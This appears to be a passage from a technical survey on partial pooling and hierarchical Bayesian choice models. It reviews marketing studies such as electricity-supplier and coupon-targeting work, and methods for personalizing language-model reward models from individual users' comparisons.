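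On simulated data with a million choices, 10,000 groups and nine coefficients per group, the method took 20 to 33 minutes on a laptop, depending on the prior. The version with independent distributions took 42 minutes, and the neural network took 87. In a real application, the method fitted 56 coefficients for each of 381 grocery stores, with a full covariance matrix, in 104 minutes.

Faster methods can pool too much. In a smaller simulation, where sampling was feasible, Zhang and colleagues measured how much varying tastes contributed to the variance of utility. The true value was 23.5, and sampling gave 20.7. Their method gave 18.1 or 20.7, depending on the prior, but the version with independent distributions gave only 15.3. Underestimating T in this way would pull individual estimates too strongly toward the average.

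### Pretrained models in place of a population distribution

*Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets, instead of estimating μ and T. TabPFN takes a table of past choices and predicts new ones in a single pass, without fitting any parameters to the data. It is trained to approximate Bayesian prediction with a prior that comes from the synthetic datasets rather than from other consumers.

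They tested it on purchases of four yogurt brands by 98 consumers, holding out each consumer's last three purchases. The probabilities below are geometric means, which correspond to the average log-likelihood.

| Method | Probability given to the chosen brand | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with complete pooling | 32% | 47.6% |
| TabPFN without consumer identities | 33% | 48.3% |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 48% | 74.5% |
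| TabPFN with consumer identities | 52% | 77.2% |

Knowing who made each purchase mattered far more than the choice between hierarchical Bayes and TabPFN. TabPFN ran in 4.4 seconds and hierarchical Bayes in 70.4 seconds. A version of TabPFN that was given only the consumer's own earlier purchases also assigned the chosen brand a probability of 48%, so its general-purpose prior did about as well here as a population distribution estimated from the other consumers.

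The advantage over hierarchical Bayes is fragile. It amounts to eight more correct predictions out of 294, and the winning version was the best of 37 on these same held-out purchases. Five consumers account for about 91% of the difference in log-likelihood. The results also depend on how much each consumer bought:

| Purchases per consumer | Consumers | Correct, hierarchical Bayes | Correct, TabPFN |
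|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 31 | 62.4% | 57.0% |
| 11–20 | 33 | 68.7% | 79.8% |
| 21–40 | 21 | 88.9% | 93.7% |
| More than 40 | 13 | 94.9% | 92.3% |

After three purchases per consumer were set aside, each consumer in the smallest group had only two to seven left to learn from, which is close to what many users of language models provide. Hierarchical Bayes did better than TabPFN for these consumers. Further training an older version of TabPFN on everyone's purchases raised its accuracy in this group to 64.5%, ahead of hierarchical Bayes by two purchases out of 93. Unlike hierarchical Bayes, TabPFN provides no μ or T that an analyst could inspect to see how strongly it pools.

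### A recipe for a neural reward model

Applying the mixed logit only to the last layer of a neural reward model takes less computation than sampling every weight for every user, which would be impractical.

The developer starts with a network trained on everyone's comparisons, freezes it, and uses the inputs to its last layer as the features φ. Each comparison then becomes a vector of feature differences, d_i. With 4,096 features, T is too large to estimate in full, so the developer must simplify it. The developer can let people differ only along a few directions, such as the leading principal components of the d_i, or describe T by a few common factors plus a separate variance for each feature. With five factors, the second method takes about 25,000 numbers.

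Next, estimate μ and T from many people. Starting from a guess, compute each person's regularized estimate, which is the θ that maximizes

Σ_i log σ(θ · d_i) − ½ (θ − μ)ᵀ T⁻¹ (θ − μ).

This is a logistic regression with a penalty for departing from the population mean. Tastes that vary little between people carry a heavy penalty, and tastes that vary widely carry a light one. The objective has a single peak, which standard methods find quickly. Then set μ to the average of the estimates and T to the average of

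V_j + (θ̂_j − μ)(θ̂_j − μ)ᵀ,

where θ̂_j is person j's estimate and V_j is its approximate posterior covariance. Apply the chosen simplification to T, and repeat until μ and T stop changing.

Without V_j, T would be too small, because the shrunken estimates vary less than people's tastes do, and each round would shrink the estimates further. In the normal model with equal sampling variances, omitting V_j drives the estimated variance to zero whenever the correct pooling weight is below 0.75. Even with V_j included, the normal approximation can underestimate T when people have made few comparisons, so the result is worth checking against a sampler on a small set of features.

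After that, serving a new user takes little computation. Their estimate starts at μ, and each new comparison requires only a small logistic regression on their own data, with μ and T fixed. The developer should not use the last layer of the original pooled model as μ, because complete pooling makes the average person's preferences look weaker than they are.

The developer should also estimate μ and T from comparisons that the network was not trained on. The network may have partly memorized its training comparisons, which would make people's choices look more predictable than they are.

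Freezing the features assumes that people differ only in how they weight a shared set of features, and that the frozen network represents everything they disagree about. Training on pooled data can make the second assumption false. If half the users are like Ruth and half are like Omar, length does not help the pooled model predict choices, so keeping information about length in the last layer does not reduce the training loss. If that information is lost, two answers that differ only in length have the same features, so d_i is zero and no number of such comparisons can show which length either person prefers. A developer can check for this problem by repeating the fit with features taken from the language model before reward training. If those features predict individual users' held-out choices better, the pooled reward model has probably discarded something people differ on.

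## What did decades of choice modelling find?

Researchers in economics and marketing have used partially pooled choice models to estimate individual tastes since the 1990s. For products such as electricity, groceries and cameras, they have measured how much a person's own choices add to what the population distribution predicts.

### How much a few choices reveal

Revelt and Train simulated 50 datasets of 300 customers each. The average error in a taste coefficient fell as customers made more choices. The simulation also shows how much of the variation in tastes the estimates captured.

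| Choices per customer | Average error | Standard deviation of the estimates across customers | Implied pooling weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The standard deviation in the third column would be 0 if every customer received the population mean and 1 if the estimates were perfect. Revelt and Train warn that it overstates how much the choices reveal. After one choice it is 0.41, although the average error has fallen by only a tenth. The square of the standard deviation is a better guide, because the variance of partially pooled estimates is ωτ² and here τ² is 1. By that measure, estimates from one choice capture 17% of the variation in tastes, and estimates from ten choices capture 68%.

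These weights closely follow the formula for numerical scores, n/(n + k), with k close to 5 in every row. The population distribution therefore carried about as much weight as five choices. As the formula predicts, later choices helped less, with the first ten reducing the average error by 0.35 and the next forty by only 0.20. The value of k is specific to this simulation because it depends on how much the options differ and how much tastes vary.

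### Choosing an electricity supplier

Revelt and Train then applied the method to what appears to be the survey that Huber and Train analyzed, in which 361 households chose among four hypothetical electricity suppliers. Nearly all the households made 12 choices, and the rest made at least 8. The suppliers differed in price, contract length, and whether they were the local utility, another well-known company or an unfamiliar one. Some charged different rates by time of day or by season.

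The average customer preferred a shorter contract, but the fitted distribution implies that about three in ten preferred a longer one, perhaps as insurance against rising prices. The first customer in the dataset was one of them, and the third preferred a well-known company to the local utility, unlike the average customer. The same dozen choices can reveal much more about some of a person's tastes than about others. In the version of the model with normally distributed tastes, the individual estimates captured 78% of the variance in customers' attitudes to time-of-day rates, 70% for contract length and 49% for dealing with a well-known company.

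To test the estimates, Revelt and Train held out each customer's last choice. Using the population distribution alone, the average predicted probability of the supplier the customer chose was 0.35. Adding the customer's earlier choices raised it to 0.50. The probability rose for 260 customers, by 0.26 on average, and fell for the other 101, by 0.12 on average.

Revelt and Train give several reasons why individual estimates made some predictions worse. The survey varied the offers as much as possible, so the last choice may have involved a trade-off that the customer had not faced before. They had also dropped attributes with no significant average effect, which some customers may have cared about. Some people may have answered erratically. Finally, chance could account for most of the worse predictions. Suppose a population splits evenly between two options, and a person's earlier choices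 correctly raise the forecast for one of them to 73%. That person will still pick the other option 27% of the time, and the forecast will then look worse than a coin flip. In the survey, predictions got worse for 28% of people.

The average probability assigned to the chosen option is also a flawed measure, because it rewards overconfidence. If someone chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, an accurate forecast gives their choice an average probability of 0.52, while a forecast that always gives A a probability of 1 gets 0.60. This may be why Revelt and Train scored higher (0.55) when they treated each customer's estimated tastes as exact than when they allowed for uncertainty (0.50). Some of the rise from 0.35 to 0.50 could also come from more confident forecasts.

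This is unlikely to be the full explanation. Huber and Train correctly predicted more than 70% of the held-out choices, with an average probability of 0.63. Their model let price sensitivity vary between people and allowed tastes to be correlated. Revelt and Train gave everyone the same price coefficient, so a richer population distribution might have improved their individual estimates too.

### Coupons based on purchase histories

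A better prediction helps a firm only if it leads to a better decision. Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996), in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, put a monetary value on information about households by using it to decide which coupons to send them. They fitted a choice model in which tastes varied randomly across households, with a distribution that depended on demographics. They compared coupon targeting based on different amounts of information, from a single purchase to a longer history that included prices and promotions.

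Targeting coupons with even a rather short purchase history produced a net revenue gain 2.5 times that of a blanket coupon, which goes to everyone. Using only a single purchase to target them produced a gain 50% larger than the blanket coupon's. These are ratios of gains, so the difference in total revenue may be small. If a blanket coupon raised revenue by 1%, coupons based on short histories would raise it by 2.5%.

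However, the estimates depend on the model being right, because Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby used the same model to choose the coupons and to estimate the profit from them. Rossi and Allenby (2003) explain in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing* that the analyst calculates a household's expected profit under each possible coupon, averaging over the posterior distribution of that household's tastes, and picks the most profitable one. The analyst then adds up these expected profits to get the value of the information. If the model exaggerates how much households differ in their response to price, the analyst will vary the coupons too much and overestimate the profit from varying them.

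Noise alone can create an apparent gain. Suppose a coupon has no effect on the profit from any household, but the firm's estimates of the effect have errors with a standard deviation of one cent. If the firm sends the coupon wherever its estimate is positive and adds up those estimates, it will expect an average gain of 0.4 cents per household. Rossi and Allenby warn that treating point estimates as exact overstates the potential profit. Averaging over the posterior removes this bias if the model is correct, because the estimated effects then shrink toward zero, but it does not protect against a wrong population distribution or a wrong model of choice.

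### Checking the coupons against real purchases

Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021), in *Optimal Price Targeting*, separated the two steps. They studied how Hellmann's, a mayonnaise brand, could choose which households to send a coupon, using 22 months of data on 581 households in Pittsfield, Massachusetts. Half of the households bought mayonnaise five times or fewer, although a model could also learn from the many shopping trips on which they bought none. They fitted ten models to the first 15 months of data, used each to choose which households should get the coupon, and estimated the resulting profits from the last seven months.

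Smith and colleagues estimated profits by inverse-probability weighting, which uses what households bought and needs no model of demand. They kept only the weeks from the last seven months with one of the two most common prices, the regular $4.79 or a discounted $3.00. The method keeps only the trips on which a household faced the price the model had chosen for it, then weights them to make up for the missing trips. Suppose a household made ten trips, each with an 80% chance of the regular price. If the model had chosen the regular price, the analyst would add up the profit from the trips at that price, divide by 0.8, and then divide by ten to get the profit per trip. If the model had chosen the coupon, the analyst would use the discounted trips and divide by 0.2 rather than 0.8.

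The method works only if discounts don't coincide with other reasons to buy mayonnaise. Smith and colleagues also excluded weeks in which competing brands were on promotion, and found that neither household characteristics nor competitors' prices predicted the remaining discounts. They could not account for stockpiling. If people buy extra jars at a discount and fewer afterwards, the estimated effect of the discount can include sales that would have happened anyway. The discounts also came with advertising and prominent displays, so a coupon on its own might have less effect.

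Sending no coupons gave an estimated profit of $5.50 per 100 customers on each shopping trip, and a blanket coupon gave $6.45. The next table shows the profit from some of the targeted policies.

| Model | With 5 demographic variables | With 15 demographic variables | With 15 demographic variables and purchase history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical logit | $7.53 | $7.48 | (always uses history) |
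| Logit with complete pooling | $5.74 | $5.77 | $7.14 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | $5.87 | $6.35 | $7.41 |
| Nearest neighbors | $4.47 | $6.00 | $7.07 |
| Random forest | $5.24 | $5.60 | $6.33 |

Hierarchical models, including one that replaced the normal population distribution with a mixture of normals, earned 13% to 16.7% more than the blanket coupon. The machine-learning methods ranged from earning 30.7% less than the blanket coupon to 14.9% more. These percentages look much smaller than the 1996 result because they compare total profits. Measured against sending no coupons, the hierarchical models gained 1.9 to 2.1 times as much as the blanket coupon. This is fairly close to the 2.5 times that Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby found with different data, which suggests that using the same model twice did not badly inflate their result.

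The differences between the better methods are small compared with the uncertainty. The standard error is $0.47 for the best hierarchical model and $0.32 for the blanket coupon, and Smith and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the leading models. In another test, a neural network with purchase histories but no demographics also earned $7.53. The hierarchical model's practical advantage is that it needs no tuning and nobody has to decide how to summarize a purchase history.

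A model can use a person's own data to improve decisions without estimating separate coefficients for that person. The completely pooled logit earned less than the blanket coupon when it used only demographics, but it earned $7.14 when its inputs included summaries of each household's purchases, such as how often it bought at a discount. The coefficients were still the same for everyone, but the predictions now varied with purchase history. The difference between $5.74 and $7.53 therefore reflects the use of purchase histories as well as partial pooling. Partial pooling earned only $0.39 more than the pooled model with good summaries, which is less than the standard error of either estimate.

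### Demographics and measures of fit

For mayonnaise, demographics added little beyond purchase history. Going from 5 to 15 demographic variables slightly lowered the hierarchical model's profit, and none of the machine-learning methods given only the basic five beat the blanket coupon. Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby had also found demographics of limited value, but Smith and colleagues used more variables and let them interact in more complicated ways. Their result makes it less likely that the earlier model was too crude to benefit from demographics.

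Background information about buyers may be more useful for products other than mayonnaise. *Scalable Price Targeting* (2019) describes a field experiment on personalized prices for businesses. Targeted prices raised profits by more than 10% over the best single price, and smaller firms that offered fewer job benefits were more likely to buy under targeted pricing. Household income and education are poor predictors of taste in mayonnaise, but a firm's size is clearly related to what it can afford.

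The mayonnaise study also found almost no correlation between measures of fit and profit. Across all the models and sets of inputs, profit had a correlation of −0.08 with the average probability the model assigned to the household's actual choice and 0.08 with the log-likelihood, both on held-out data. The random forest with five demographic variables had the highest average probability, but using it to target coupons earned less than sending none.

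Households bought no mayonnaise on 96% of their trips, so any model that usually predicts no purchase will look accurate, and the models' average probabilities ranged only from 92.5% to 94.1%. A coupon's profit depends on how much a discount changes a household's chance of buying, and that change has little effect on these averages. An analyst who had picked the model with the highest average probability would have lost money by sending coupons based on it.

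### Learning from a camera buyer's first few choices

None of these studies of real choices compared partial pooling with a separate fit for each person. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) did so in *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes*, using a survey in which each person made 16 choices between digital cameras, with the option of buying none. They fitted three kinds of individual estimate to each person's first few choices and tested how well each estimate predicted that person's last four.

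The first was close to no pooling and used only the person's own choices, with a weak penalty to keep the coefficients finite. The second used a broad prior fixed in advance, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for most coefficients, and assumed that everyone dislikes higher prices. The third started from that prior and estimated the population distribution from everyone's choices.

As expected, the separate fits predicted poorly when they had only a few choices to learn from. The fixed prior did best with few choices, and the learned population prior did best only after 9 to 12. This is surprising because, in theory, the population distribution should matter most when each person has supplied little data. Shen and colleagues suggest that the data must first contain enough information to show how tastes vary across the population.

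That is plausible, but their method may be partly responsible. It trains a neural network on simulated people to infer tastes from choices. It then averages the network's inferences about the real people to get a new prior, and repeats. They prove that, with exact calculations and unlimited people, no round makes the fit to the population worse, so the weaker results with few choices must come from the limited sample, the approximations, or both. Their theory also implies that progress is slower when the choices carry little information about tastes, so the learned prior may have needed more rounds.

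The method is designed for problems where the likelihood has no usable formula, such as modeling epidemics. The camera model is an ordinary logit, which hierarchical Bayes can fit directly, but Shen and colleagues did not test it. In Liu and Zhang's yogurt data, hierarchical Bayes did better than TabPFN's general-purpose prior for the consumers with the fewest purchases. The camera result is therefore weak evidence against learning a population distribution from short histories, though it shows that a poorly estimated distribution can be worse than a sensible guess.

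When Shen and colleagues simulated data with normal noise, where each person's data were informative, the learned prior did almost as well as the true population distribution. Its mean squared error was 0.034, compared with 0.033 for the true distribution and 0.410 for the fixed prior. The researchers had deliberately given the fixed prior the wrong mean and spread, so this test favored the learned prior.

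### From products to text

The statistics of pooling are the same whether people choose between cameras or between a language model's answers, and data on each person is scarce in both cases. Rossi and Allenby note that panels of shoppers rarely contain more than 20 observations per household in a product category. We should therefore expect a new user's first few comparisons to help more than later ones. But a dozen judgements of text will probably reveal less about a person than a dozen choices between electricity suppliers.

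In the electricity survey, the researchers needed only six variables to describe an offer and could vary them from one choice to the next. Nobody designs a language model's answers this way. Accuracy, tone, length and structure tend to change together, and many of the qualities that people react to are not on any list. The closest equivalent to the product studies is the Arena analysis by Fradkin and colleagues, which has 17 coefficients per user. It can estimate a user's taste for tables, but not for dry humor unless someone first measures how much of it the answers contain.

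Omitted attributes may therefore be a larger problem for text than they were for Revelt and Train, who knew which attributes they had left out. Revelt and Train suggest keeping attributes with no significant average effect if they might matter to some individuals. But a network trained on everyone's comparisons tends to lose the features that people disagree about.

Prices also provide a common unit for measuring preferences between products. Revelt and Train could divide a taste coefficient by the price coefficient and conclude that the average customer would pay 2.5 cents more per kilowatt-hour for the local utility than for an unfamiliar supplier. This ratio does not depend on how consistently people choose. Comparisons of text usually involve no price, so a developer cannot use a similar ratio to compare the strength of two people's preferences.

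It's also unclear how well a person's taste in answers to one kind of request would predict their taste in answers to another. Rossi and Allenby cite evidence that a household's sensitivity to prices and promotions is similar across product categories, but that people's brand preferences change with the circumstances in which they use a product. A taste for short answers could follow either pattern. If it is stable like price sensitivity, a person's choices between recipes will help predict how long they want an explanation of tax law to be. If it changes with circumstances, a developer may need separate estimates for different kinds of request, with even less data for each.

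The mismatch between fit and profit could easily recur with reward models. If most comparisons include one answer that nearly everyone prefers, a reward model can predict those well but get the closer ones wrong, where the choice depends on individual taste. A developer would learn more from a blind test in which each reward model picks answers for real users and the users say which they prefer.

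## How has partial pooling been built into reward models?

Some methods use partial pooling to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale, while keeping one reward model for everyone. Others use it to estimate what each person wants, so the reward model can rank the same answers differently for different people. Researchers were inferring what people want from their behavior, and pooling those estimates, well before language models.

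### Before language models

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) extended it to several people at once. Each person has their own reward function, drawn from an unknown population distribution. The probability that a person takes an action is proportional to exp(cQ), where Q is the action's long-run value to them and c is how consistently they choose high-value actions. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model with c as the person's scale. The population distribution has its own prior, which makes the method hierarchical Bayes.

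They tested it on simulated people in small artificial environments. Its advantage over imitating each person grew as they increased the number of tasks from one to ten, because more tasks give a better estimate of the population. They credit Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes with an earlier hierarchical model of several people's preferences, from 2009.

Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, applied partial pooling to a phone app that decides when to suggest a short walk. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps a person takes in the next 30 minutes. The model predicts it from a weighted sum of features, such as the time of day, the person's location and whether the app sent a suggestion. Person i's weights are

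w_i = w_pop + u_i, where u_i ~ N(0, Σ_u).

Here w_pop corresponds to μ, and Σ_u to the covariance matrix T. The algorithm re-estimates Σ_u by empirical Bayes as data arrive, so it pools more when people respond more alike. It then sends a suggestion with a probability equal to its current estimate of the probability that sending one is better.

For example, suppose there are one feature and two users, w_pop has a prior mean of 0 and variance σ_w², and each person's deviation from it has variance σ_u². If the first user has supplied plenty of data and the second none, the second user's estimate starts at σ_w²/(σ_w² + σ_u²) times the first user's. The more people differ, the less one person's responses affect the starting estimate for another.

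Tomkins and colleagues tested their partial pooling method, IntelligentPooling, on simulated users built from a six-week trial with 41 adults. Its regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best action, was 26% lower than that of a competing method that pools people through a network of similarities. In one simulation, sending a walking suggestion was the better choice in 75% of situations for half of the users and 25% for the rest. Complete pooling sent suggestions to the two groups 49% and 46% of the time, no pooling 65% and 49%, and IntelligentPooling 59% and 36%. Partial pooling separated the groups best but was still far from the ideal rates.

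A pilot with ten people showed that the method could run in a live app, but it was too small to measure any health benefit. Because there was so little data, the researchers let only two weights vary between people, one for usual activity and one for overall response to a suggestion.

### Shrinking each rater's use of the scale

Some people score most answers between 70 and 90, while others use the whole range from 0 to 100. Raj corrects for this with PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), the most explicit use of partial pooling in language-model feedback so far. PEBS leaves the reward model unchanged and estimates a straight line for each rater that converts its reward r into a score s:

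s = α_j r(x, y) + β_j + noise.

The slope α_j is how many points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward, and the offset β_j is the score they give an answer whose reward is zero. The steps are:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons, then freeze it.
2. Fit α_j and β_j to each rater's scores by least squares.
3. Compute the sampling variance of each slope, v_j = σ² / (n_j Var_j(r)), where σ² is the noise variance, n_j is the rater's number of scores, and Var_j(r) is the variance of the rewards of the answers they scored.
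4. Subtract the average v_j from the variance of the fitted slopes to estimate τ², and replace a negative result with zero.
5. Average the slopes, weighting each rater by 1/v_j, to get the population mean.
6. Pull each slope toward that mean, with weight τ²/(τ² + v_j) on the rater's own slope.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the offsets.

Step 5 weights each rater by 1/v_j, while Morris's method uses 1/(v_j + τ²). The Step 5 weights give the raters with the most informative data too much influence on the mean, though this probably matters little with more than a thousand raters.

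For PRISM, Raj trained a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, and calibrated it for 1,394 raters. Raj divided each rater's scores into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on the 100-point scale.

| Calibration | Error | Change from complete pooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| Complete pooling: one line for everyone | 25.52 | |
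| No pooling: a separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Partial pooling: PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

The 95% interval for the 8.58% gain runs from 7.6% to 9.4%. Most of the gain comes from giving each rater their own line, since partial pooling reduced the error of no pooling by only 1.7%. That small improvement is about what the theory predicts for people with this much data. Raj estimates that offsets have a variance of 116 across people (a standard deviation of about 11 points) and that a single score has a noise variance of about 552. For a person with 46 scores, the PRISM average, the sampling variance of the offset is about 12 if we center rewards on their average over the answers that person rated. The pooling weight on the person's own estimate is then 0.91, so shrinkage can improve it only slightly.

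The offsets also account for most of the improvement. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The offset gain comes from learning that some raters are generous and others are harsh. It doesn't depend on predicting which answers people like, because it appears even when Raj shuffles the reward model's outputs. The slopes need a working reward model, but adding them to the offsets improves the result by only about one percentage point.

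When Raj held out whole conversations instead of random scores, the gain fell to 5.88%. Scores from one conversation share a topic and a sitting, so a random split tests the calibration on conversations that also supplied its training scores. P-GenRM, which groups users around learned prototypes, gained 8.13% on the stricter test but needs more computation for each prediction.

### Replications and failures

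PEBS also reduced the error by 9.66% on the PluriHarms harm ratings. On both PRISM and PluriHarms, it helped with all three reward models that Raj tried. On OASST2, the gain was only 1.21% when Raj grouped the ratings by author.

On PluriHarms, shrinking only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse than complete pooling, and Raj concludes that both are necessary. This is odd, because if some people give higher ratings than others, correcting their average ratings should help by itself. The correction could make predictions worse if the fitted offset depends on the fitted slope. For instance, a steep line may have a low offset, and combining that offset with the average slope would give predictions that are too low. But Raj reports measuring rewards from each rater's average, which should prevent this.

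The failures occurred on HelpSteer2, a dataset that scores each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It does not identify its raters, so Raj treated the five qualities as if they were five raters. When Raj trained the reward model on coherence scores, the effect of PEBS on the error in predicting coherence depended on the base model. The error fell by 42% with Phi-3-medium, averaged over five training runs, and by a statistically uncertain 20% with Mistral-Small. It more than doubled with Yi-1.5 and nearly tripled with Llama-3. When Raj trained on verbosity instead, the coherence error fell by 42% to 43% with all four models, but the verbosity error rose with all four.

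In the two worst cases, the reward model's predictions were bunched around a few values, which makes a slope hard to estimate. Shrinkage should give such slopes little weight, but the weight depends on τ², and five "raters" are too few to estimate τ² reliably. These tests show that the procedure can fail badly with a poor reward model and a tiny population. Whether the error rose or fell, the results are weak evidence about calibrating real people's ratings, because the five qualities do not behave like people drawn from a population.

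### Why calibration does not change the ranking

PEBS has a more basic limit. For two answers to the same prompt, the difference in calibrated reward is

[α_j r(x, y) + β_j] − [α_j r(x, y′) + β_j] = α_j [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)].

The offset cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, and a positive slope preserves the sign of the difference, so the answer with the higher reward before calibration still has the higher reward afterwards. Raj proves this and confirms it on PRISM, where the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher reward in 68.34% of pairs with both complete pooling and PEBS. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinkage, and it was close to zero.

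Calibration can still change how confident the predictions are. Raj reports that it lowered the average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs by 5.7%, and attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets. But the loss is −log σ(α_j [r(x, a) − r(x, b)]), where a is the chosen answer and b the rejected one. The offsets cancel out of it, so they cannot have lowered it directly, and any improvement has to come from the slopes α_j.

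A likelier explanation is that smaller slopes reduce the loss from confident mistakes. If the reward model favors the wrong answer by 2 units of log-odds, the loss is 2.13, and halving the slope cuts it to 1.31. If it favors the right answer by the same amount, halving the slope raises the loss only from 0.13 to 0.31. Reducing the slope for people whose choices the reward model predicts badly would therefore lower the loss a lot on some pairs and raise it slightly on others. This fits Raj's finding that the average loss fell while the median hardly changed. People with unusual offsets may also have unusual slopes. For example, someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to separate good answers from bad ones.

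Raj argues that calibration matters for training language models too, because reinforcement learning uses the size of rewards as well as their order. The benefit is limited for a model that serves one person. Adding the same offset to every answer's reward does not change which behavior earns the most reward. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. Multiplying the reward by α_j has the same effect as dividing that penalty by α_j, so developers could adjust the penalty instead.

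Raj also relabeled comparisons using the calibrated rewards and trained new language models on the new labels. Accuracy on comparisons from people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But if the slopes are positive, calibration does not change which response wins in a pair judged by one person, so relabeling with the original reward model should have produced the same labels. This experiment is therefore not good evidence for personal calibration.

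PEBS estimates scale rather than taste. For each person, it multiplies every taste in the shared reward model by the same number, so it can represent someone who reacts more strongly than average but not someone who wants something different. If complete pooling has given length a coefficient of zero because Ruth and Omar disagree, the coefficient stays zero whatever the slope. Calibration helps predict the score someone will give, or put many people's scores on a common scale before averaging them, but choosing a different answer for Omar requires a model of his tastes.

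### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each person's tastes with a vector of numbers, z, that has no preassigned meaning. A neural network takes the prompt, the answer and z, and returns the reward r(x, y, z). For a person who chose a_i over b_i in comparison i, the likelihood of all their choices is

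L_j = ∫ [ Π_i σ( r(x_i, a_i, z) − r(x_i, b_i, z) ) ] p(z) dz,

where p(z) is the prior.

This is the mixed logit likelihood with z in place of the taste coefficients. If the reward were linear, with r = (μ + Cz) · φ, and p(z) were a standard normal distribution, people's tastes would be normal with mean μ and covariance CCᵀ, as in the mixed logit. The method therefore learns a population distribution of rewards even if p(z) is fixed, because it uses everyone's comparisons to train a shared network that turns z into rewards.

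To avoid a separate calculation for each person, Poddar and colleagues train a second network, called an encoder. It takes a person's comparisons and returns a distribution q(z) that approximates their posterior. For all of one person's comparisons together, the training objective is to maximize

E_q[ Σ_i log σ( r(x_i, a_i, z) − r(x_i, b_i, z) ) ] − KL(q ‖ p).

The first term is higher when q favors values that explain the person's choices well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, lowers the total as q moves away from the prior. The total never exceeds log L_j and equals it only when q is the exact posterior, so raising the total both fits the population model and improves the approximation.

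The penalty produces the same shrinkage as the formula for scores. If Ruth reports a single taste as y, with sampling variance v, and the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the best q is the exact posterior, with mean y/(1 + v) and variance v/(1 + v). The pooling weight is 1/(1 + v). Some developers multiply the penalty by a constant β, which changes the amount of pooling. The best unrestricted q is then proportional to prior × likelihood^(1/β), so setting β to 2 halves the weight of each comparison.

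An encoder can infer a new user's tastes almost instantly, but it must first be trained on examples from other people. Sometimes the trained encoder ignores the user's comparisons and returns the prior for everyone, which amounts to complete pooling. This failure is called posterior collapse.

Poddar and colleagues report that variational preference learning improved on existing methods by 10% to 25% on language tasks with conflicting groups of users. But in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) later found that it predicted choices less accurately than complete pooling on all three of their datasets. On PRISM, its accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 60.1% for complete pooling.

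### A prior learned from the population

Lee and colleagues developed variational reward factorization to make more use of what people have in common. It learns several shared reward functions, which might correspond to styles such as concise or formal, and gives each person a weighted average of them. Each reward function has a matching normal distribution in the space of z, and the prior for a new person is an equal mixture of these distributions. Training adjusts the distributions along with the rest of the model, so the method learns the prior from the population instead of fixing it in advance.

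The encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution and combines these distributions, weighting each by its precision, as in the model for scores, so clearer comparisons count for more. The person's weight on each shared reward function depends on how close the combined distribution is to that function's distribution. The squared distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, averaged over the dimensions of z.

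This rule does not necessarily pull people whose preferences are uncertain toward the population average. If the distributions for the shared reward functions are equally wide, more uncertainty about a person changes their squared distance from every distribution by the same amount, which doesn't affect the weights. Two people with the same combined mean therefore get the same reward model, even if one has made three comparisons and the other fifty. If the widths differ, a person whose preferences are more uncertain gets more weight on the broader distributions. Any other shrinkage must come from the encoder, which the penalty trains to place people where the prior probability is high.

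Lee and colleagues tested the prior by removing it or replacing it with a standard normal distribution. The table shows how often each version predicted the preferred answer, on an average that gives equal weight to people from the training data and new people.

| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated users) | TL;DR (summaries) | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| Factorization without a prior penalty | 93.3% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
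| Factorization with a standard normal prior | 91.7% | 61.1% | 60.2% |
| Factorization with a learned prior | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

The learned prior did best on all three datasets. On PersonalLLM, a standard normal prior was clearly worse than none, which suggests that pulling people's estimates toward the wrong population can be worse than not pulling them at all. But the learned prior may also have helped by keeping people's distributions near those of the shared reward functions, which the weights depend on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing the population.

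On PRISM, the improvement over complete pooling is only 1.7 percentage points. The geometric mean of the probability given to the answer people chose rose from 50.3% to 53.0%, which is still close to a coin flip. For new PRISM users, the advantage over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9 percentage points, when the method had only one comparison from each user, as the theory of pooling predicts.

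### Bayesian pairwise merging

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use comparisons to build a language model for each person. They start with a library of models, each trained for one quality, such as readability. Averaging the models' parameters with different weights produces models with different trade-offs. The method, Bayesian pairwise merging, infers non-negative weights w that sum to 1. The log-odds of a choice are (w · d_i)/t, where d_i is the rescaled difference between the two answers' scores on each quality, and t is larger for people whose choices are noisier.

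The prior on w is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, whose mean gives every quality equal weight. Shen, Wu and colleagues set its spread from correlations between the quality scores, without using anyone's preferences. Everyone shares the library and the prior, but the method does not learn from other people's tastes. When it has little data on a person, it pulls their estimated weights toward equal weights, even if people on average weight the qualities unequally.

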